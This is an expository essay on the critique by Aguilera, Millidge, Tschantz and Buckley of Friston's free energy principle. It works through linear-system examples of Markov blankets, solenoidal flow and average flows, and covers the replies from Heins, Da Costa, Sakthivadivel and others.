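# "How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?": the critique by Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley

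## The free energy principle and the steps of its derivation

The free energy principle is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's claim that one can describe a very wide class of systems as performing Bayesian inference, that is, as revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If a system has a statistical boundary between inside and outside (a Markov blanket) and settles into a steady state, its internal states behave as if they encoded beliefs about what lies outside it. The equations that govern the inside of a cell, for example, should match those of a standard procedure for approximate inference, so one can describe the cell as inferring even if it doesn't calculate anything. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) gives the example of a mercury thermometer, which one can treat as a physical object responding to heat or as a device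 that infers the temperature of its surroundings.

The principle is also the theoretical backing for active inference, a family of models in which an agent perceives and acts to reduce free energy under a model of its world. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022) observe in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that these models do not depend entirely on the mathematics behind the principle, but draw much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from it. The yearly number of papers on the principle roughly doubled between 2013 and 2017, and again by 2020, but very few of them worked through every step of the derivation for a specific, well-understood system.

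Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley concluded that the assumptions of the derivation hold only in a narrow range of cases, and that even in those cases the result is a poor guide to what the system does.

Aguilera and colleagues test the derivation on linear systems with weak couplings. In a linear system, each variable changes at a rate proportional to the current values of the others, plus noise, and the steady state is always a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. If the couplings are also weak, every quantity in the derivation can be written as a short series in the coupling strengths, which shows which terms vanish without relying on a simulation that might miss something. Aguilera and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that steps that fail here are unlikely to hold in more complicated systems, because stronger couplings add terms that tie inside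 to outside. They leave strongly coupled and nonlinear systems to later work, and mention research on chaotic oscillators that points the other way. In the preprint, they thank Friston, Da Costa and Parr for comments on the manuscript, so the principle's defenders knew the argument before the journal published it.

### Noisy systems and their steady states

The derivation starts from a system whose condition at any moment is a list of numbers, z. The list changes according to

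dz/dt = f(z) + ω.

The function f is the flow, which gives the direction and speed the system would have at z without noise. The term ω is random noise with covariance 2Γ, so the matrix Γ measures how strongly the noise affects each variable.

Friston sorts the variables into four groups. For a cell, the internal states x are the chemistry inside it and the external states y are its surroundings. The sensory states s, such as those of the membrane, and the active states a, such as those of the protein filaments beneath the membrane that move the cell, lie between the two. Sensory and active states together make up the blanket states b, which need not form a physical surface. For example, activity in the retina and movements of the eye could be the blanket states between the visual cortex and an object in the room.

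Many noisy systems settle into a steady state. The variables go on changing, but the probability p(z) of finding the system in a given condition stays fixed. The surprisal of a state is ℑ(z) = −log p(z), which is high for rare states and low for common ones. Under conditions that linear systems always meet, one can then rewrite the flow in terms of surprisal:

f(z) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(z).

The gradient ∇ℑ points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. The term −Γ∇ℑ pushes the system down this gradient, towards more probable states, offsetting the scattering caused by noise. The term Q∇ℑ is the solenoidal flow. The matrix Q is antisymmetric (flipping it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry), so this flow runs at right angles to the gradient, along lines of equal probability. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain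 path.

A system of two variables shows the difference. Suppose that dz₁/dt = −z₁ − wz₂ and dz₂/dt = wz₁ − z₂, each with independent noise of the same strength, Γ = 1. After a disturbance, the system drifts straight back towards zero if w = 0 and spirals back if w = 2. The snapshot probabilities are identical in both cases, because w appears only in Q and the steady state is the same round Gaussian distribution centred on zero for any w. Physicists describe the spiralling case as out of equilibrium. Living things are also out of equilibrium, since breathing and other biological rhythms involve this kind of circulation, so a theory of life cannot simply set Q to zero.

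### Free energy

Now suppose that an observer has access only to the blanket states and wants to know about the external ones. The best answer available is the conditional distribution p(y | b), which is usually too hard to compute. Variational inference, a standard technique in statistics, replaces it with a simpler distribution q(y | θ), often a Gaussian centred on an adjustable guess θ, and improves the guess by lowering the variational free energy:

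F(θ, b) = −log p(b) + KL[q(y | θ) ‖ p(y | b)].

The first term is the surprisal of the blanket states. The KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another; it is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprisal, and equals it when the model of the external states is exact. In the simplest case, where both distributions are Gaussians with the same variance v, the divergence is (θ − m)²/(2v), where m is the most likely external state. Moving θ down the slope of F moves the guess towards m. Showing that a physical system acts as if it were inferring requires finding something in it that moves as θ does.

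### The chain of steps

Aguilera and colleagues set out the argument as a list of conditions and assumptions, which come to six steps.

1. The flow has a perception-action interface. External and sensory states respond to y, s and a, while active and internal states respond to s, a and x. Inside and outside thus influence each other only through the blanket states. This supplies the causal picture of something that senses and acts, and the critics grant it.

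2. The system has a steady state, and Γ and Q do not vary from one state to another. This step ties motion to probability, because it allows the flow to take the form (Q − Γ)∇ℑ. The critics grant this as well.

3. The blanket states form a Markov blanket: p(y, x | b) = p(y | b) p(x | b). Once one knows b, learning x adds nothing about y. It then makes sense to speak separately of the most likely internal state, m_x(b), and the most likely external state, m_y(b), for each blanket state. The critics dispute that this holds in more than special cases.

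4. No solenoidal coupling links the four groups, so Q contains only blocks that connect y with y, s with s, and so on. The step concerns the average flow, the rate of change of a variable averaged over all cases that share the same blanket state. For the external states it equals (Q_yy − Γ_yy)⟨∇_yℑ⟩ + Q_yb⟨∇_bℑ⟩ + Q_yx⟨∇_xℑ⟩, where the angle brackets denote that average. Only the first term has the form of a free energy gradient, and the assumption removes the others. The critics dispute it on the same grounds as the blanket.

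5. A synchronisation map σ links the two most likely states: m_y(b) = σ(m_x(b)). It carries statements about the outside over to the inside. The critics find that such a map exists in many linear systems.

6. The average flow describes the motion of the most likely state: dm_y/dt ≈ ⟨f_y⟩. With this step m_y follows the free energy gradient, just as θ does in variational inference, and through the map m_x does too. A weaker version holds only that the system behaves "on average" as if it were descending the gradient. The critics reject both versions, because the average flow leaves out the system's history.

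The interface, the steady state, the blanket and the limits on Q determine how general the principle is, and the last step of the derivation matters most for how informative it is.

The synchronisation map is what lets Friston speak of internal states tracking external ones, and it demands surprisingly little. In a Gaussian steady state both m_x and m_y are linear functions of b. Take one variable of each kind, all with mean zero, and suppose that m_x = 0.5b and m_y = 0.2b. Then b = 2m_x, and so m_y = 0.4m_x, which is the map. In general the formula is

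σ(m_x) = ρ_y + Σ_yb Σ_xb⁻¹ (m_x − ρ_x),

where ρ stands for the means and Σ for the blocks of the covariance matrix. It is enough that different blanket states always yield different most likely internal states, which takes at least as many internal variables as blanket variables. Nowhere does the calculation use the independence of x and y given b. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that in a linear system any set of variables can mediate such a map, blanket or no blanket, provided that the relevant covariance blocks are invertible. Friston's side had often presented the map as a consequence of the blanket. If two quantities need only correlate with a third to have one, its existence is weak evidence that either represents the other.

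### How solenoidal flow became the central issue

Friston first argued that living systems must minimise free energy because the sensory states of a system that did not would spread without limit, and so it could not exist. In 2013 he called this argument somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy. He also argued that Markov blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act over short distances, since whatever lies between two distant regions will screen one from the other. A cell surface would qualify as a blanket, but a candle flame would not, because the rush of gas molecules destroys any pattern of interaction almost at once. In the equations, however, he expressed the blanket as a rule about which variables drive which, the condition that Aguilera and colleagues call the perception-action interface.

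*A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019), a book-length manuscript, broadened the claim further. It offers a theory of every "thing", meaning anything with internal states that can be separated statistically from the rest of the world, so the blanket is now defined in terms of probabilities.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) showed that the causal and statistical definitions are not equivalent. One of their counterexamples has a single variable of each kind. It includes every link the interface permits, each with strength −2/3, and no others. If s and a formed a Markov blanket, the entry for x and y in the inverse of the covariance matrix would be zero. It is −12/85, so x and y still have a correlation of about 0.15 given s and a. Biehl and colleagues also built a system that has the blanket but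 not the interface.

Biehl and colleagues also criticised the free energy lemma, the 2013 statement that one can always write the flow of internal and active states as a descent on free energy. Taken literally, the lemma needs a model q that depends on the internal states alone, and they gave systems for which no such model exists. Where one does exist, its divergence from the correct distribution can be arbitrarily large. They noted that the 2019 version avoids these counterexamples by assigning the beliefs to the most likely internal state m_x(b) instead of the actual internal state x. But m_x(b) is a function of the blanket states and can contain no information that they lack, so it is unclear why one should attribute the beliefs to the inside of the system at all. The critique does not apply to models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start.

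Friston and colleagues quickly replied in a February 2020 preprint that some of the observations were correct but that none confounded the principle. They conceded that an interface does not generally imply a blanket, nor a blanket an interface. They answered that the principle applies only where a blanket arises under sparse coupling (their term for the missing links), a condition the early papers had not stated. They also argued that only the slope of the divergence matters, not its size, because adding a constant to free energy leaves every gradient unchanged. This defends the equations of motion, but it is a weaker defence of the word "inference", because a model that is badly wrong by a constant amount follows the same gradient as an accurate one. They accepted that nothing guarantees the amount is constant, and that the Bayesian reading "emerges only in expectation".

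They still had to say which systems have both the interface and the blanket, and their answer depended on Q. In the form they propose, solenoidal coupling must vanish between the pair {y, s} and the pair {a, x}, but it may remain within each pair, for instance between the air and a vibrating eardrum. This is looser than the fourth step in the chain, which allows no such coupling between any of the four groups. Aguilera and colleagues could not see how the looser form leads to free energy minimisation, because the remaining coupling terms stay in the average flow. They report similar problems under either restriction.

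## When a causal boundary is also a statistical one

Three variables are enough to show why a perception-action interface does not guarantee a Markov blanket, as Biehl and colleagues had found with four. A sensory state s drives an external state y and an internal state x with the same strength c, and y and x never touch:

ds/dt = −s + ω_s

dy/dt = −y + cs + ω_y

dx/dt = −x + cs + ω_x

Each variable decays at rate 1 and has its own noise, with Γ = 1. There is no active state, which keeps the arithmetic short.

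At steady state the covariances are constant, so whatever increases them must balance whatever reduces them. The variance of s is 1. The drive from s adds c per unit of time to cov(y, s), while decay removes 2 cov(y, s), so cov(y, s) = c/2. The same reasoning gives cov(x, s) = c/2 and cov(y, x) = c²/2.

The present value of s accounts for part of the covariance between y and x. For Gaussian variables, that part is cov(y, s) cov(x, s)/var(s) = c²/4, which is half of the total, so c²/4 remains. Given s, y and x each have variance 1 + c²/4, so their remaining correlation is c²/(4 + c²).

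| Strength c | Correlation of s with y | Correlation of y with x, given s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

The correlation remains because y and x are both still affected by past values of s, which cannot be determined from its present value. For example, two rooms that share a radiator stay warm for a while after someone turns it off. A visitor who finds the radiator cold and one room warm can guess that the other room is warm too.

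At c = 0.1 the blanket is almost perfect, but s is then almost unrelated to the outside. In this system, s screens y from x less well as the relationship between s and y gets stronger.

### Which linear systems have a blanket

Aguilera and colleagues derive the general result by collecting the links between variables in a matrix C. The block C_ys, for instance, holds the strengths with which sensory states drive external ones. Every variable has decay rate 1 and the same noise strength, here called g. As in the counterexample of Biehl and colleagues, the test for a blanket is whether the block H_yx of the inverse covariance matrix, H, is zero. For a system with the interface,

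H_yx = −(C_ys C_xsᵀ + C_ya C_xaᵀ)/(4g) + terms of third order and higher.

The products pick out blanket variables that drive both the outside and the inside. In the example, s does this, and the formula gives −c²/4. Because the formula has no first-order term, a very weakly coupled system can appear to have a blanket. The blocks can contain any number of variables, so the formula also covers large systems.

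In some systems, a causal boundary is also a statistical one, at least approximately. If every link is as strong in one direction as in the other, H is proportional to the matrix of couplings, so a missing link between y and x appears directly as a zero in H. The blanket is then exact at any coupling strength for which the system is stable. In a weakly coupled one-way loop, where y drives s, s drives x, x drives a and a drives y, x and y are independent given the blanket to second order, because no blanket variable drives both. With one variable of each kind and four equally strong links, this independence is exact, but with unequal links a dependence generally appears at fourth order. The two products can also cancel, for example if s pushes y and x in the same direction while a pushes them in opposite directions just as hard, but a small change in any of these strengths undoes the cancellation.

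Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, tested two nonlinear systems for Markov blankets. They computed the conditional mutual information between inside and outside, which is zero only if the blanket is exact. One of the systems was a pair of Lorenz models, which have three variables each and are known for their chaotic motion, coupled through one variable each. Friston, Heins and others had earlier found a blanket in a Gaussian approximation to this pair. Ten million simulated trajectories, without that approximation, showed a clear dependence between inside and outside, whereas an uncoupled pair showed almost none.

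The other system was an Ising model, a network of units that each take the value +1 or −1 under the influence of their neighbours. It had only six units, so its steady state could be computed exactly for each of 10,000 random sets of couplings. The blanket was exact when the couplings were symmetric, but with asymmetric couplings the dependence grew as the system moved further from equilibrium, especially near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues point out that both systems are small, and say the idea that high dimension guarantees blankets "remains a speculation".

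### Why the solenoidal condition demands symmetry

The requirement that there be no solenoidal coupling between the four groups fails sooner, at first order. To that order, the entry of Q for two variables is g/2 times the difference between their links in the two directions. In the three-variable example, Q_ys = c/2, which is 0.05 at c = 0.1. That is twenty times the correlation that violates the blanket condition.

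The interface makes some of these entries impossible to balance. Active states drive external ones, but external states do not drive active ones, so Q_ya = (g/2)C_ya has nothing to cancel it. The same goes for the link from sensory to internal states. Aguilera and colleagues find that the only general way to meet the condition is to cut both of these links and make the rest symmetric, which leaves a chain: y–s–a–x. Active states in such a chain can affect the surroundings only by way of the sensory states, and sensory states can reach the interior only by way of the active ones. Probability can still circulate within a group, but not between groups. (If the variables have unequal noise, "symmetric" means that the link into the noisier variable must be stronger in proportion.)

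Aguilera and colleagues think living things lack this symmetry because they need interactions that are stronger in one direction than the other. Organisms use these interactions to keep their inside different from their outside and to regulate the matter and energy they exchange with their surroundings. The paper cites research on cell membranes, whose inner and outer faces differ in composition. The argument is qualitative, since the paper does not estimate Q for any cell or brain. Still, it is hard to see how a cell that takes in nutrients and expels waste could meet the condition even approximately.

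### What Heins and Da Costa concede and what they defend

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that missing links do not guarantee a blanket. They show that a linear system without direct links between y and x has a blanket exactly when the products Q_yi H_ix sum to zero over all variables i outside the external group. In the example at c = 1, the only nonzero product is Q_ys H_sx = ½ × (−⅓) = −1/6, which is also the value of H_yx.

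Friston and colleagues had proposed a looser restriction on Q, with no entries between {y, s} and {a, x}, which Aguilera and colleagues call the canonical form. Under this restriction, the condition reduces to Q_ys H_sx = 0. With the full interface, it holds automatically, because internal states drive neither external nor sensory states, and in the canonical form these two absences together force H_yx and H_sx to be zero. The open question is therefore how often Q has the canonical form.

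Such systems do exist, and they need not be symmetric throughout. Here is one with Γ = 1, leaving out the noise terms:

dy/dt = −y + s + a

ds/dt = −3y − 3s − a

da/dt = −s − a + x

dx/dt = −s − 3a − 3x

The canonical form has the interface and an exact blanket, and it is out of equilibrium. Only the link between s and a has to be equally strong both ways. This class is wider than the symmetric chain but still narrow. With one variable of each kind and fixed noise, the interface leaves twelve coefficients free and the canonical form only nine. Twelve coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of fitting the canonical form exactly.

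Heins and Da Costa reply that rarity depends on which systems occur in nature. They argue that if real interactions are local, Q and H will both contain mostly zeros in a large system. Two long lists that are mostly zeros rarely have non-zero entries in the same place, so the sum of the products of their matching entries will very probably be zero.

Heins and Da Costa's argument depends much on the assumption that H is mostly zeros. As they themselves explain, a zero in H means that two variables are independent given all the others, so this assumes that most pairs of variables are already separated in the way a blanket requires. The non-zero entries are also not randomly placed. In a weakly coupled system, Q_ys is typically non-zero where y and s interact, and H_sx where s and x interact, so the products Q_ys H_sx are typically non-zero at just those variables that lie between outside and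 inside. Adding 997 unrelated variables to the three-variable example makes Q and H almost empty, but at c = 1 the correlation between y and x given s is still 0.2.

They leave it to future work to check whether realistic models are local in this sense. In nonlinear systems Q can vary from state to state, so their argument also requires that the solenoidal coupling between two variables depend only on those two variables.

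*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) makes the bolder claim that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets. It treats the critique as a study of very small systems, comparable to damped springs with one degree of freedom each, and concludes that blankets are rare in small systems and ubiquitous in large ones. This description fits the critics' simulations, which had six variables, better than their algebra, since nothing in the formula for H_yx shrinks merely because a system has more parts.

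### Keeping the blanket and adding circulation

Heins, in a separate comment, starts from a steady state that has a blanket and asks how much circulation it can tolerate. The system in Heins (2022), *Particular flows and attracting sets*, has one external state y, one blanket state b and one internal state x. All have noise strength Γ = 2, and the inverse covariance matrix, with the states in that order, is

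H = [2 1 0; 1 2 1; 0 1 2].

The zeros in the corners express the Markov blanket condition. Heins then adds solenoidal coupling of strength γ between y and b, and of strength λ between b and x.

For a given b, the most likely internal state is x = −b/2, and free energy is lowest along this line. Heins holds y at various values and finds where b and x come to rest. If γ = 0, the resting points lie on this line for any λ. Otherwise, they lie on a different line, and the flow no longer points down the free energy gradient. So in this system, only the solenoidal coupling between external and blanket states has to vanish, and the stricter rule that Q must not link any of the groups is unnecessary for this result.

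The equations for γ = 0 and λ = 1, again without noise, show what the remaining coupling does:

dy/dt = −4y − 2b

db/dt = −2y − 3b

dx/dt = −y − 4b − 5x

With y held fixed, b settles at −2y/3 and x at y/3, so x = −b/2, as Heins says. But the last equation contains y, so the external state drives the internal one directly, a quarter as strongly as the blanket state does, which breaks the perception-action interface.

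Choosing other numbers does not help, because the strength of the direct link is −λ times the entry of H that connects y with b, and that entry is zero only if y has no statistical connection to the blanket. A three-variable system of this kind can have both the interface and the blanket only if it has no circulation.

Heins acknowledges that any solenoidal coupling here creates a direct link between inside and outside in at least one direction. He notes that recent papers on the principle still count a one-way link as sparse coupling. But the first step of the derivation rules out a direct link in either direction, and that step justifies calling s "sensory". Here x responds to y directly rather than through s. Splitting the blanket into sensory and active states, as in the four-variable system above, avoids the direct link. Heins expects his result to carry over to such systems but presents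 this as speculation.

### Weak blankets

Since cells and organisms exchange matter with their surroundings, an exact blanket may be the wrong requirement. In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, Sakthivadivel (2022) proposes a looser standard. He takes the sum of products that Heins and Da Costa derived, calls it the blanket index, and says that a system has a weak blanket if the index is small compared with its largest possible value.

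His main theorem concerns a system of n variables in which no single product is larger than h, so that the largest possible index for one pair of variables is h(n − 1). The probability that the actual index exceeds a fraction ε of this maximum is at most

2 exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.4 per cent. The theorem assumes that the products behave like independent random numbers with an average of zero, although a corollary allows some dependence among them. Sakthivadivel justifies the zero average by a separation of timescales, arguing that fast exchanges between a system and its surroundings average out, so most entries of Q are effectively zero on the slower scale at which one observes the system.

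The problem is the division by h(n − 1). In the three-variable example at c = 1, the index has size 1/6, which is 1/12 of the maximum when h = 1. Adding 997 unrelated variables lowers this fraction to about 1/6,000 but leaves the correlation between y and x given s at 0.2. A system can therefore acquire a weak blanket even though its inside and outside depend on each other as much as before. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, an index almost a hundred times as large as the biggest single product would still count as small.

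Sakthivadivel acknowledges that he has proved only a relative result, and that his assumptions describe a more particular class than generic physical systems. He does not simulate a concrete system. A better basis for calling a blanket nearly exact would be a measure that does not shrink just because unrelated variables are added, such as the conditional mutual information in the Lorenz and Ising tests.

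### Blankets that move

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, work within Friston's framework but agree with the critics about steady states. They write that systems whose inside and outside interact only through a boundary do not generally have a blanket in their steady-state distribution. They look for the blanket in whole histories of the boundary instead of its momentary states. They also drop the assumption that a blanket is always made of the same material. This lets them treat a flame as an object, although Friston had used a candle flame in 2013 as his example of something without a blanket.

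Their algorithm receives measurements of many small elements over time. It labels each element at each moment as environment, boundary or object, and fits a simple model of how the three parts influence one another. An element cannot pass from environment to object without first belonging to the boundary. Almost any system contains a huge number of possible blankets, so the algorithm favours the partition that gives the most compact description of the whole.

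Beck and Ramstead tried it on four simulated systems:

- In a Newton's cradle with five balls, the most common solution labelled the swinging balls as the object and the resting ones as the environment. Balls joined the boundary only briefly, around collisions. An older method that assumes a fixed blanket always picked out an object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved.
- On a burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the travelling flame as the object, with a boundary in front of it and another behind. Some runs chose the burnt section instead, but those solutions fitted less well.
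- In a cell-like cluster of simulated particles, it found five objects, among them an early and a late form of both the membrane and the nucleus.
- For a single point moving on the Lorenz attractor, it labelled one lobe of the path as the object, the other as the environment, and the crossing between them as the boundary.

These partitions mostly match what a person would see, as Beck and Ramstead wanted. But they are weak evidence that blankets are common, because the algorithm assumes there is one. Its model allows no direct influence between object and environment, so every solution it returns has a blanket. The labels can therefore mean little, as in the Lorenz case, where there is only one point and it is never inside anything.

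## Whether the free energy gradient describes what a system does

Even if a system meets all the earlier conditions (the interface, an exact blanket and no solenoidal coupling between the groups), the last step of the derivation still has to connect free energy with what the system does. This step fails because it treats two different rates of change as one, and Aguilera and colleagues consider this failure their more important finding.

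A thermometer illustrates the difference, where b is the reading and y is the room temperature. Each reading has a most likely room temperature, m_y(b), which changes only when the reading does. The average flow ⟨f_y⟩ for a reading of 20 degrees is how fast the room is warming or cooling, averaged over all the moments when the thermometer reads 20. Only the average flow is linked to free energy, but m_y is the quantity that should move like the guess θ in variational inference.

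### Two rates of change in a linear system

For weak couplings, Aguilera and colleagues write both rates in terms of the matrix C, where C_yb is the block of links from blanket to external states and C_by the block in the opposite direction. With decay rates of 1 and means of zero, to first order

dm_y/dt = −½(C_yb + C_byᵀ)(b − ω_b)

⟨f_y⟩ = −½(−C_yb + C_byᵀ) b.

The noise ω_b in the blanket affects the most likely state, m_y, but not the average flow. C_yb also has opposite signs in the two equations. If the solenoidal condition holds, C_yb equals C_byᵀ and the average flow is zero, although m_y keeps moving.

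Take one external and one blanket variable, each driving the other with strength 0.1:

dy/dt = −y + 0.1b + ω_y

db/dt = −b + 0.1y + ω_b

When b = 1, the most likely y, m_y, is 0.1. The average flow of y is then −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. But b falls at an average rate of 0.99, so m_y falls at a rate of 0.099.

The average flow also vanishes at stronger couplings. At a fixed b, the slope of surprisal with respect to y is positive on one side of the most likely state and negative on the other, and its average over all cases is exactly zero. The same is true of the slope with respect to x. In the expression for the average flow from the fourth step of the derivation, this leaves only

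⟨f_y⟩ = Q_yb ∇_bℑ(b),

which is solenoidal flow. The fourth step discards this term and keeps the one that resembles a free energy gradient, which is zero. Heins makes a related point in his comment: the slope of free energy is "trivially" zero at the most likely internal state, so a comparison with the average flow there has little interest. He agrees with the critics that the average flow does not generally follow the gradient, and therefore studies internal states away from the most likely one, where the slope need not vanish.

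According to Aguilera and colleagues, the two rates agree at first order only if there is no noise and the blanket states do not affect the outside, as with a passive observer. This exception doesn't help the principle, because a stable linear system without noise settles at a single point, leaving no spread of probability from which to calculate surprisal. A one-way link from outside to blanket also violates the solenoidal condition.

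### Simulations and a two-variable example

Aguilera and colleagues also simulated two systems, each with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, and with couplings chosen at random as +0.1 or −0.1. For each system, they summed the average flow over time and compared the result with the actual path of m_y. One system was the symmetric chain, with a noise amplitude of 0.1. The other, meant to be the most favourable case, was a one-way loop without the link from blanket to outside, with a noise amplitude of 0.001. In both systems, the accumulated average flow drifted like a random walk, but the actual m_y did not.

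This is a harsh test, because small errors in a rate grow when one adds them up for long enough. An example with two variables avoids the problem by comparing the rates at a single moment:

dy/dt = −y + 1.2b + ω_y

db/dt = −y − b + ω_b

Both noises have strength Γ = 1. Balancing gains and losses at steady state, as in the three-variable example, gives

var(y) = 1 + 1.2 cov(y, b)

var(b) = 1 − cov(y, b)

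1.2 var(b) − var(y) − 2 cov(y, b) = 0.

The solution is var(y) = 1.0545, var(b) = 0.9545 and cov(y, b) = 0.0455. (The preprint swaps the two variances, which does not affect the argument.) The most likely y for a given b is therefore (0.0455/0.9545)b, or about 0.048b.

| At b = 1 | Value |
|---|---|
| Most likely y | 0.048 |
| Average flow of y | −0.048 + 1.2 = +1.15 |
| Average rate of change of b | −0.048 − 1 = −1.048 |
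| Expected rate of change of the most likely y | 0.048 × (−1.048) = −0.05 |

The average flow points away from zero, but the most likely y moves towards zero. If m_y followed the average flow, it would grow at 24.2 times its own value and pass 5 within 0.2 units of time. The actual system spirals into the origin. Without noise, starting from b = 1 and y = 0.048, y rises to about 0.39 in 0.7 units of time and then falls back. So the average flow gives the direction in which y first moves, but it does not describe how y moves over time.

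The example's solenoidal coupling is Q_yb = 1.1, which violates the condition that connects average flow with free energy, and the whole +1.15 is solenoidal flow. The example therefore shows that an average flow can mislead, but not that a free energy gradient can. Supporters could fairly say that the principle doesn't cover this system. In systems that do meet the condition, such as the symmetric pair above, the average flow of y is zero and gives no information about where m_y is going.

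### Inference "on average"

On the strict reading of the last step, the most likely state itself descends the gradient. Aguilera and colleagues note that the 2019 and 2020 papers on the principle support this reading, because they use one symbol for both rates of change. On the weaker reading, inference happens only on average. Friston and colleagues compared this to how neuroscientists average many responses to the same stimulus to find the typical one.

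The weaker reading first needs a new map, because by the chain rule the synchronisation map σ links the rates of change of the two most likely states, m_y and m_x, but not their average flows. Suppose a blanket variable b drives y with strength 0.3 and y drives b with strength 0.1, while b drives x with strength 0.1 and x drives b with strength 0.3. To first order, m_y and m_x are then both 0.2b, so σ equates them, but the average flows have opposite signs, +0.1b for y and −0.1b for x.

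Aguilera and colleagues think that deriving a separate map between the flows can repair this in linear systems. But under the solenoidal condition both average flows are zero, so the new map would only relate zero to zero.

They also object that the average leaves out history. In the two-variable example, y typically lies within about one unit of 0.048 when b = 1. It rises at a rate of 2.2 if it is at −1 and falls at 0.8 if it is at 2. Which happens depends on where y has been, but the average flow combines all the possible rates into a single value, +1.15. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what a particular organism will do next.

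The comparison with averaged brain responses doesn't fully answer this. Neuroscientists line up their recordings at the moment of the stimulus, so the average still shows what happens first and what happens later. But an average over all moments with the same blanket state mixes moments before and after a disturbance.

For the same reason, the critics see a conflict between the principle and enactive theories of cognition, which hold that an organism makes sense of its world through its history of interactions. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer had already argued in 2021 that the two are incompatible. Di Paolo (2022) commented on the critique in *A test run of the free energy principle: All for naught?*

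### Was the strict reading ever part of the principle?

The first defence is that the principle does not need the strict reading. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept the critics' results but take them to show how not to read the principle. They agree that the average of a flow is not generally the flow of an average, and they trace the confusion to an equation in a 2020 paper by Parr, Da Costa and Friston. The equation has the rate of change of the most likely external state on its left side and a surprisal gradient on its right. They say the left side should have been in angle brackets to mark an average.

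The brackets in the equation are ambiguous. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel describe them as an average over the random noise, but this average removes only one of the two differences between the rates. In the symmetric pair at b = 1, the expected rate of change of m_y is still −0.099 after averaging over the noise, while the gradient at m_y is zero. If the left side instead means the average flow, the equation is correct, but both sides are zero.

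They also argue that the critics expect too much of free energy gradients. Imagine a flow on a plane, (−x, −y), that runs straight towards the origin. Turning every arrow by 90 degrees gives the flow (y, −x), which circles the origin forever. A linear rule links the two flows, and both vanish at the origin, but they carry a particle along very different paths. Similarly, they say, the synchronisation map matches the minimum of surprisal over external states with the minimum of free energy over internal states, but does not make the paths to those minima alike. They add that the principle leaves open whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described as if they did.

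This answers the charge that the equation is false, but it supports much of the charge that the principle is uninformative, because two systems can share a resting point and have almost nothing else in common, as the circling flow shows. The earlier papers described the *dynamics* of the most likely internal state as a gradient flow, which is a stronger claim.

### Are linear systems a fair test?

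Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, also accepts the mathematics but objects to the choice of systems. A linear system returns on average to a single fixed point, its most likely state. He calls this "mode-matching" and distinguishes it from "mode-tracking", in which the most likely state itself moves and the system follows it. He concludes that applying the principle to such simple systems teaches us little, and expects it to be most informative for nonlinear or chaotic ones. He also says that the simulations show too few samples to represent what the principle describes.

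The point about samples does not affect the algebra or the two-variable example, which average over every possible case. The fixed point is also a weaker defence than it seems, because the derivation uses the most likely y *given b*. That value moves whenever b does, even though the overall average of y never moves in a linear system. The critics also point out that the theory was designed for Gaussian steady states, which in most cases means linear systems. If the theory is not useful for these, the principle is less general than the phrase "any system with a Markov blanket" suggests.

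Sakthivadivel's more constructive proposal is to assign probabilities to whole paths instead of momentary states, building on the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum calibre. One fixes what is known about the average path, then chooses the distribution over paths with the greatest entropy, so as to assume nothing else. If the steps are independent, the result is a chain of separate beliefs, one for each moment, and the system appears to infer its most likely next state and move to it. He offers this as a conjecture, without proof.

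### Probabilities over paths

Friston and six colleagues, including Sakthivadivel and Heins, took up this approach in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023), which also proposes a definition of agents as "strange" particles. *On Bayesian Mechanics* describes the path version as the simplest and most general form of the principle. In place of the steady state it puts the probability of each path from a given starting point. The surprisal of a path is

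A = −log p(path | starting point),

and the principle describes a system by the path for which A is smallest.

For one variable with dz/dt = f(z) + ω, this surprisal is the integral over time of (dz/dt − f)²/(4Γ), plus a term that in a linear system is the same for every path of a given duration. The integral measures how strongly the noise must push the system away from the motion it would follow without noise. Suppose f = −z, Γ = 1 and the system starts at z = 1. If it decays towards zero as it would without noise, the integral is zero. Staying at 1 for one unit of time requires a constant push of 1, so the integral is 0.25 and this path is e^(−0.25), or about 0.78, times as probable as the decaying one.

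The change removes several of the critics' objections. A system no longer needs a steady state, so the path version can cover things that grow, age or die. The conditions on Q and H also disappear, since both matrices describe a steady-state distribution.

The blanket also becomes much easier to obtain. In the three-variable example, y and x stayed correlated because both carried traces of the past of s. Knowing the whole path of s removes that correlation, just as someone with a full record of the radiator learns nothing about one room from the temperature of the other. This holds for any system with the perception-action interface and independent noise in each group, because the probability of a path is then a product of factors, one for each group, and no factor contains both y and x.

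The objection about history also no longer holds, at least in its original form. In the two-variable example, the most probable path from b = 1 and y = 0.048 is the spiral, with y rising to 0.39 and then falling back. *On Bayesian Mechanics* identifies this path, the path of least surprisal, with the expected flow, f, which means it can be found by solving the original equations without the noise. The path version therefore describes the motion correctly, but anyone who can write down the path probabilities already knows the equations of motion, so it is unclear what free energy adds to the prediction.

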